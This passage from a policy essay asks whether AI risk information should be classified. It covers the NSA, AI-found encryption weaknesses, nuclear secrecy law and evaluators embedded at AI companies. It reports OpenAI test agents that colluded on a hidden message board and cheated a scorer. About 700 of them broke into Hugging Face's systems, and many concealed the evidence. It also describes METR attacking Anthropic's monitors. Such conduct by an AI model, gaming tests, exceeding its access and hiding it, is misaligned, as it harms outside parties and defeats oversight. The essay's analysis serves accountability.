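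The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit. It also limits the tests to cyber capabilities, so even if officials published them all, the public would not learn how the government judges other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons.

The White House announced on 3 August that its AI framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Even so, officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies in August, and generally left out smaller developers and those whose models anyone can download.

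The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Officials have withheld the framework without classifying it, as they did with the reactor accident drafts of 1965. In both cases, companies with a stake in the document read it before the public could. People can request the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can refuse for reasons other than national security.

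In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest companies, which know how the government will review their models when no one else does. Semafor's commentary also objected on safety grounds that regulators do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and that people have little reason to trust a review they know nothing about. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for "verifiable evidence" in place of "institutional faith".

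The same Semafor commentary also defends the government. It argues that officials have little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify that an AI model is safe, and that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on what is coming, including tools for cyber attack and defence that it would want to keep private anyway.

That is a good reason to classify the tests and thresholds, which might show a rival what the NSA can do and what worries it. It is a weaker reason to withhold the procedures, which officials chose not to classify and had already shown to several companies. Anyone who relies on the government's reviews would also want to know if its methods are still crude.

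### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects bank transfers, messages and passwords with mathematical problems that are practically impossible to solve without a key. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

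The companies had promptly informed the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

Three days earlier, the NSA had publicly urged an immediate move to the newer encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that AI companies had warned the agency privately, and that the NSA believed adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

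*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, reports that the private discussions began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind code-breaking. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This fits the joint statement, because a weakness can make a code easier to attack without making an attack practical.

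Officials and companies told people about the hazard and how to protect themselves, but withheld the method, which would help an attacker. The commission did much worse after Bravo, when it refused even its patients' doctors the information they asked for. But the dates are secret too, so nobody outside can tell how long the warning took. If adversaries were storing encrypted data, they could later be able to read any sensitive message that people sent with the older encryption during those months. Officials may have needed the time to check the findings and prepare instructions, and VandeHei reports that the NSA went public sooner than the companies had expected.

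### The NSA's requests to stop research

VandeHei also reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause their work on breaking encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. He wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

A Reuters article, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), was more definite. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October. The article also reported that Google's research had come to a near standstill in November.

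The NSA had also shown the companies proposed rules. AI company staff would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant these as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Officials often require clearances for sensitive government work, but they have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

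No official had confirmed the requests by 8 December. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to confirming that the government was in charge when he told a podcast that "who sees what when" in such research was a decision that the government "correctly has decided they get to make". The *New York Times* had also reported, three days before Reuters, that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. The requests are therefore fairly well supported, but the details of the proposed rules depend on Reuters' two sources.

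Geller (2026) reported on 7 December, in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, that companies and independent experts objected to research controls because they would damage national security. A Reuters source said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. This suggests that the government had not yet classified all of the research.

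VandeHei's most striking claim has less support. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or his sources, or explain what the rejections involved. Trump's order gives officials no power to block a release, so the companies may have agreed to wait, or officials may have pressured them in ways nobody has described. Conner had already called the system "de facto" licensing in October.

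VandeHei likened the arrangement to a "secret regulatory regime", although he approved of the government's caution over encryption. If he is right, officials have judged some models too risky to release as planned, and the public doesn't know which models they were or what the danger was. The NSA also has a conflict of interest somewhat like that of the old Atomic Energy Commission. It spies by breaking other people's codes, so it can gain from keeping a weakness secret, but it also advises Americans on how to protect themselves, and in this case it did warn them.

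### Nuclear secrets in a model's answers

Some of what AI models write may already be secret under the Atomic Energy Act, because Restricted Data is secret from the start, whoever creates it. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, argues that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb could therefore be Restricted Data, even if the model assembled them entirely from public sources.

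They rely on a case from 1979, when the Department of Energy sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had worked this out from interviews and public information. The department's lawyers conceded that the science was public but argued that the danger lay in explaining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge, with some reluctance, temporarily blocked publication. AI models are good at combining scattered facts in this way.

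However, the case only weakly supports prosecuting an AI company. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts, and the government dropped the suit later that year after a newspaper printed similar information. Zhang and Henderson cite no case in which a court has applied the act to an AI model.

They suggest that the law might treat a model differently depending on how a company releases it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the answers, so perhaps only a dangerous answer would be Restricted Data. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, users can remove most safeguards. If users could retrieve nuclear secrets from those weights, the weights themselves might be classified from the start, but the company could not take them back.

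The act's penalties for passing on Restricted Data depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson think that a company's public warnings about nuclear risks could help prove that it had reason to expect harm. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to seeing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. If courts accepted this argument, warning the public would increase a company's legal risk, which might discourage companies from doing so.

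Secrecy also makes it hard for companies to test their models for nuclear risks. Without access to classified information, their staff may not be able to tell whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. For a year, NNSA staff tested Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous answers in a secure environment. The agency then drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic without revealing more sensitive information.

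Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. They tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, and the NNSA checked the results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. All the mistakes, 3.8% of the total, were among the worrying prompts, of which the classifier missed 5.2%. If h is the share of prompts that were worrying, then

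0.052h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73.

Only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts in all, about 80 of them harmless, the method that gave a limit of one in 500 for reactor accidents would give a 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate of about 3/80, or nearly 4%. A perfect score on so few prompts is weak evidence about ordinary use. When Anthropic tried the classifier on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognised that they were harmless.

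Outsiders can thus judge roughly how well the filter works. But in its account of the project, Anthropic did not report what the NNSA had learned about how much Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, which is the hazard the filter is meant to control.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Some researchers want the government to classify the science behind AI as well. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a system in which certain agencies could classify AI research, including work by private companies and universities. Researchers could publish their findings only after the government declassified them. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from hostile groups and to slow the development of very powerful AI that might pursue goals its developers did not intend.

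Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent. Apart from nuclear information, the government can ordinarily classify only what it owns, produces or controls, so officials could not declare a company's research secret on their own. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. The major questions doctrine in American law requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. Even with that authority, an agency might write its rules too slowly to keep up with the research.

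The First Amendment, which protects free speech, would be a bigger obstacle. Mark and Scher expect it to cover academic research on AI and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. A rule forbidding researchers to publish would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional, and to defend one, the government must prove that publication would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

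A working method for breaking the encryption that banks use might pass that test. The government would find it much harder to show that a general improvement in how companies train AI models passes, because any disaster would depend on what other people later built with it. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the outcome may depend on convincing a court that AI with unintended goals is dangerous enough.

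Courts have already considered secrecy about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had developed as an academic project, but the government required a licence under its arms export rules. A federal court agreed with him that the software was a form of speech. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so how far the First Amendment protects software is still unsettled. Anyone who challenged the NSA's proposed rules could use similar arguments, but a court may never have to decide the question as long as companies pause voluntarily.

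### What companies keep to themselves

Companies need no secrecy law to keep quiet about an unreleased model. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, described how developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition for school students, but did not plan to release it for months.

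The essay gives two main reasons for the delay. Companies need time for safety tests, and a model that speeds up their own research is worth more if competitors cannot use it. The second reason becomes stronger as models improve, so a company might never release its most capable systems. The joint statement on encryption shows why this matters for safety. The researchers found the weaknesses with models that the public could not use or examine.

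An unreleased model can still do harm. Staff may give it access to their company's code and training systems, where it could misuse computers or pass on hidden flaws to the next model. Someone could also steal it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* cites a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and a government employee who accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025.

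Outsiders often cannot tell how well companies guard against theft. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for AI developers, from protection against amateur hackers to protection against the world's most capable attackers. Google disclosed that it had aligned its Gemini 2.5 model with the second level, but according to the essay, it was impossible to place every company on the scale. Publishing too much detail about defences would help thieves, but a company could name its level while revealing little else.

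The essay described the dangers of internal models as invisible to the public, policymakers and outside auditors. That is now too strong, because Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outside evaluators access on agreed terms. The essay recommended that the government require companies to disclose more about their internal models and security plans, and suggested security clearances for key staff.

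### What the law makes companies disclose

American disclosure rules for frontier AI come mainly from the states. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of those risks.

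The rules for unreleased models are weaker. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the state does not have to publish these summaries. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. The law exempts both kinds of report from the state's public records act, so the public generally cannot see them. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

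The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents to the authorities, but it does not generally require them to publish the incident reports.

The state laws may not last. By June 2026, members of Congress from both parties had drafted a bill that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state AI laws. The federal government may also have exclusive authority over nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson warn that, if it does, a state law on AI's nuclear risks could be invalid because the Atomic Energy Act already covers them.

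## Would classifying AI risk information weaken outside scrutiny?

Classifying AI risk information would end some kinds of outside scrutiny and hardly affect others. AI companies and federal officials already keep much of this information from the public without classifying it. Outsiders have still examined some of it, and several now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI under contract. If the government classified the information, anyone who examined it would need a security clearance, and officials would decide what the public could read afterwards.

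### Who checks frontier AI

None of the groups in the table works for an AI company or for a federal agency that promotes AI.

| Who checks | What they need to see | Effect of classification |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators | Unreleased models, records of what the models did, safety tests, staff | Only people with clearances could continue, and officials would control their reports |
| Academics and independent researchers | Released models, and companies' own findings to compare with theirs | They could still test released models but would lose the companies' findings |
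| Journalists | Documents, published reports and people willing to talk | Their sources would risk prison |
| Courts | Internal records and witnesses | The government could ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret |
| State governments | Risk summaries, incident reports and audits | Officials without federal clearances could not read them |
| Foreign governments | Incident reports and test results | They would depend on Washington's willingness to share |

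Released models are the easiest to check, because anyone with an account can test one. But Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that independent researchers lack legal protection and a system for sharing the flaws they find. Many tell nobody, or tell only one developer even when other companies' models have the same flaw. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form, legal terms to protect researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that would send each report to every company affected. The centre could do little with classified flaws, because most of the people who needed its reports could not receive them.

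Courts and journalists depend on documents that others hand over. Researchers at the AI governance group GovAI and three other institutions warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) that once a company shares incident reports or board minutes with an evaluator, a court may be able to demand them. This gives companies a reason to share less, even when the information isn't classified.

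State and foreign governments also increasingly rely on outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and a European Union code of practice that commits companies to outside testing of their models. If the evidence were classified, an Illinois auditor would need a federal clearance and could not show the results to a state official who lacked one.

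### What evaluators may see and publish

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model through an online connection shortly before its release. Apollo Research, one of these evaluators, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage is too late to catch harm during the company's internal use of the model, and that such harm depends partly on how well the company monitors its models.

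In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, was given inside access and spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, including some that would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours.

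In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host outside evaluators on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

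| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company can have removed | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
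| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can the evaluator disclose that removals affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six METR staff have moved into Anthropic's offices, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still insist on redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei had proposed limiting redactions to material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else.

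Even limited redactions can remove most of the important evidence. On 5 November METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed, as far as it could, which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

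The public still learned something from the assessment that Anthropic had not disclosed. In August the company had publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, where it said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with this figure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

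Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI to examine whether models try to undermine the company's control of them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits on its work as essential to the deal. For example, if OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff have told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes plans for METR to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

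Transluce has less freedom to publish under the arrangement described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will examine at least one internal-only model and cannot publish the results, but they will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce can report what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the work.

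Critics were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily inviting credible evaluators but has not kept Altman's promise.

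The agreements already resemble a small clearance system, with approved staff, company devices and a review before publication. The main difference is that METR, Apollo and Transluce can tell the public when redactions have weakened their reports, whereas officials who classified the same evidence could forbid this.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outsiders from AI safety organisations to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

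In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat in a test of hacking skill. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Many agents also tried to hide evidence of cheating, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

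The investigators planned to work at OpenAI for two days but worked there for six, because OpenAI invited them back to fill gaps in their data. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and they took no payment. They could not question the unreleased model behind most of the activity, and Charnock and colleagues note that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

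OpenAI also limited what they could investigate. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much the agents had compromised, and whether the company's own inquiry and repairs were adequate. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The company could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work, but Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from cases they pointed out, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

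OpenAI was one of the first to use the findings, acknowledging in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. Reporters used both documents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the attack had involved about 700 agents, when people had previously believed there were one or two. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also covered what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

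Other evaluators drew lessons for their own work. Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues recommended wider access and a narrower right to redact, citing the limits on the investigation.

### If the government had classified the incident

If officials had wanted to classify everything about the break-in as soon as they heard of it, they would probably have needed a new law to classify a private company's records.

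OpenAI would still have had its own records and a strong reason to repair its systems, so it could have gone ahead with the most urgent work. Officials could also have warned Hugging Face privately. Hugging Face might have found traces of the intrusion on its own servers, but only OpenAI had the transcripts that showed what the agents were trying to do.

The three investigators would then have needed clearances, which can take months. In fact they published 44 days after the end of the main period they studied. Officials could have used people who already had clearances, but few experts know how to investigate the behaviour of AI agents, and requiring a clearance would have left far fewer to choose from.

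Without a public report, people would have gone on thinking that one or two agents were responsible, and they would have had a less accurate idea of why the break-in happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's first account as agents breaking in to steal solutions to the test. Some did want solutions, but the investigators found that learning how to fool the scorer was a more common motive. A company that worried only about stolen answers might secure them and leave the scoring system exposed.

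Other AI companies needed the findings too. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents and METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations. Officials could have shared a classified report with cleared staff at the largest companies, but academics, smaller developers and most evaluators would not have seen it.

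The public would also have had less reason to demand better access. NPR links Altman's promise to the alarm that followed the details of the attack. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that misalignment incidents and faster progress had persuaded some researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon. Those who worked at the companies might have known about the attack anyway, but they would have found it much harder to persuade anyone else.

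Some of this loss happened without classification. OpenAI's agreement kept the investigators from examining the earlier and later events, and no law required the company to give them any access.

### The arguments for secrecy

Theft by a rival state is a serious danger. A detailed account of how a leading company trains its models could save a competitor months of work, and each outsider who reads it is another target for spies. Under a contract, the company can sue an evaluator who leaks. Classification adds background checks, secure rooms and the threat of prison. If training methods are as important to national security as some officials believe, protecting them with only a contract seems careless.

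Companies can reduce the danger of theft by keeping evaluators on site, having them use company computers, and limiting what they can copy. Charnock and colleagues point out that training data of this kind is mainly sensitive in bulk, so evaluators can often work with a sample. Fear of theft doesn't justify hiding how many agents attacked Hugging Face, since that number would not help anyone build a model. But theft is a concern for some evidence about risk. The records that revealed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up might also have shown competitors how to catch up, and a government could reasonably want to protect those records.

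Some findings are dangerous to publish. If an evaluator discovers a way to get instructions for a biological weapon from a widely used model, publishing the method would help attackers before the company could block it. The same is true of a method for breaking encryption. Secrecy is easiest to defend in these cases because the people at risk do not need to know the method to protect themselves.

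Most findings about AI risk are less dangerous to publish. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes flaws in a model's behaviour from security vulnerabilities, which attackers could soon exploit and which have a feasible technical fix. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which include the most serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards. It classes most of the issues it studies as behavioural flaws. A tendency to deceive users, for instance, is of little use to a criminal, and other researchers need to know about it so they can look for it in other models.

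A company may also need time to repair a weakness before anyone announces it, but this usually justifies only a short delay. Anthropic took less than a day to fix one of the faults METR found, and security researchers routinely agree on a date after which they may publish. Classification usually lasts far longer. Under rules that President Obama issued in 2009, an official who cannot identify an earlier date for declassifying a document normally classifies it for ten years. Some repairs take years, as replacing the internet's encryption will, but they require so many people to act that the government has to warn them early.

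Classification would not necessarily prevent independent review. Drell's panel used secret evidence to find serious faults in nuclear weapons, and it published its main conclusions. Unlike today's evaluators, cleared experts with legal powers could have examined the months that OpenAI excluded from the Hugging Face investigation, and an AI company might show them evidence that it would never let METR publish. A well-informed secret panel might therefore provide a better check than public reports from which the company has removed most of the evidence.

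However, the advantage comes mainly from the legal powers, which a government can grant without classifying the results. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and federal examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that evaluators could publish a redacted report and, in the most serious cases, send a nearly complete one to a government body. Officials could then see the secret evidence, and the public would still have an independent account of the rest.

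A closed panel also works best when experts agree on how to judge the evidence. By 1990 physicists and engineers had studied nuclear weapons for more than four decades. Cotra argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is still young and has no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a safety test only because training taught it to game the test. Cotra therefore doubts that anyone can develop sound safety standards from judgements based on evidence that others cannot examine.

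METR's November assessment supports her. The evaluators wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it. A few more cleared experts would have helped, but they might have been just as unsure. Other researchers would have needed to see the evidence to test the interpretations.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

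People have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons has become dominant and is misdirecting AI policy. Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

She accepts that the analogy is useful in one respect, because in both cases a great deal depends on one person's judgement. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people. But nuclear weapons kill directly, within minutes of a launch, while much of the harm from AI would come later, when other people misused a model a company had released. She quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release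 of such a powerful and widely usable capability.

Gibbons's criticism weakens the case for copying nuclear secrecy. Businesses, hospitals and individuals use AI models every day and can act on a warning, whereas few people outside the armed forces ever handled an atomic bomb and ordinary citizens could do nothing to make one safer. But she mainly discusses weapons, and civilian reactors are a closer match for AI. Private companies built them for profit, officials wanted the industry to grow, and people had to decide whether the plants were safe before the worst accident had happened.

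Outsiders could observe fallout for themselves, but they could not observe a reactor accident that had not happened. AI risk resembles both. Anyone can test a released model, and mathematicians outside the companies could discover the same weaknesses in encryption, but outsiders usually cannot test an unreleased model. The Hugging Face attack was an exception because the agents left OpenAI's systems, much as the *Lucky Dragon* carried ash home to Japan. The ash contained most of what the chemists needed, but the agents' reasoning stayed in OpenAI's records.

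The commission could have published its reactor accident study without helping anyone build a reactor. Fallout was harder to discuss safely, because its quantity and composition revealed something about the bomb's design. For AI, the difficulty depends on the finding. The number of agents that took part in an attack reveals almost nothing about how to build a model. Prompts that extract weapons advice are dangerous to publish, but an evaluator can usually report that they exist. Evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models is the hardest to publish safely, because the same records can reveal both the danger and the method.

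The commission promoted nuclear power and also decided which doubts about it the public would hear. AI companies are in a similar position, since they sell the models whose risks they investigate. Anthropic's public statement about its research speed was firmer than its private one, although Brinsa's account does not show that the company meant to mislead. Authority over AI is less concentrated than it was under the commission, because private companies build the models and several federal agencies deal with their risks. But the government also wants American AI to succeed, and the NSA can gain from keeping weaknesses secret. Classification would move the decision about what to publish from one interested party to another, unless Congress gave that decision to an independent body.

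The islanders of Rongelap never got a warning they could have acted on. With AI, who should be informed depends on the hazard. If a flaw affects only a company's internal monitoring, the company's engineers can fix it, and a cleared inspector could check the fix. If AI agents attack other companies, the possible victims need to know what to look for. If a weakness affects encryption that almost everyone uses, the people who must act include bank managers, hospital administrators and foreign governments, very few of whom have American security clearances.
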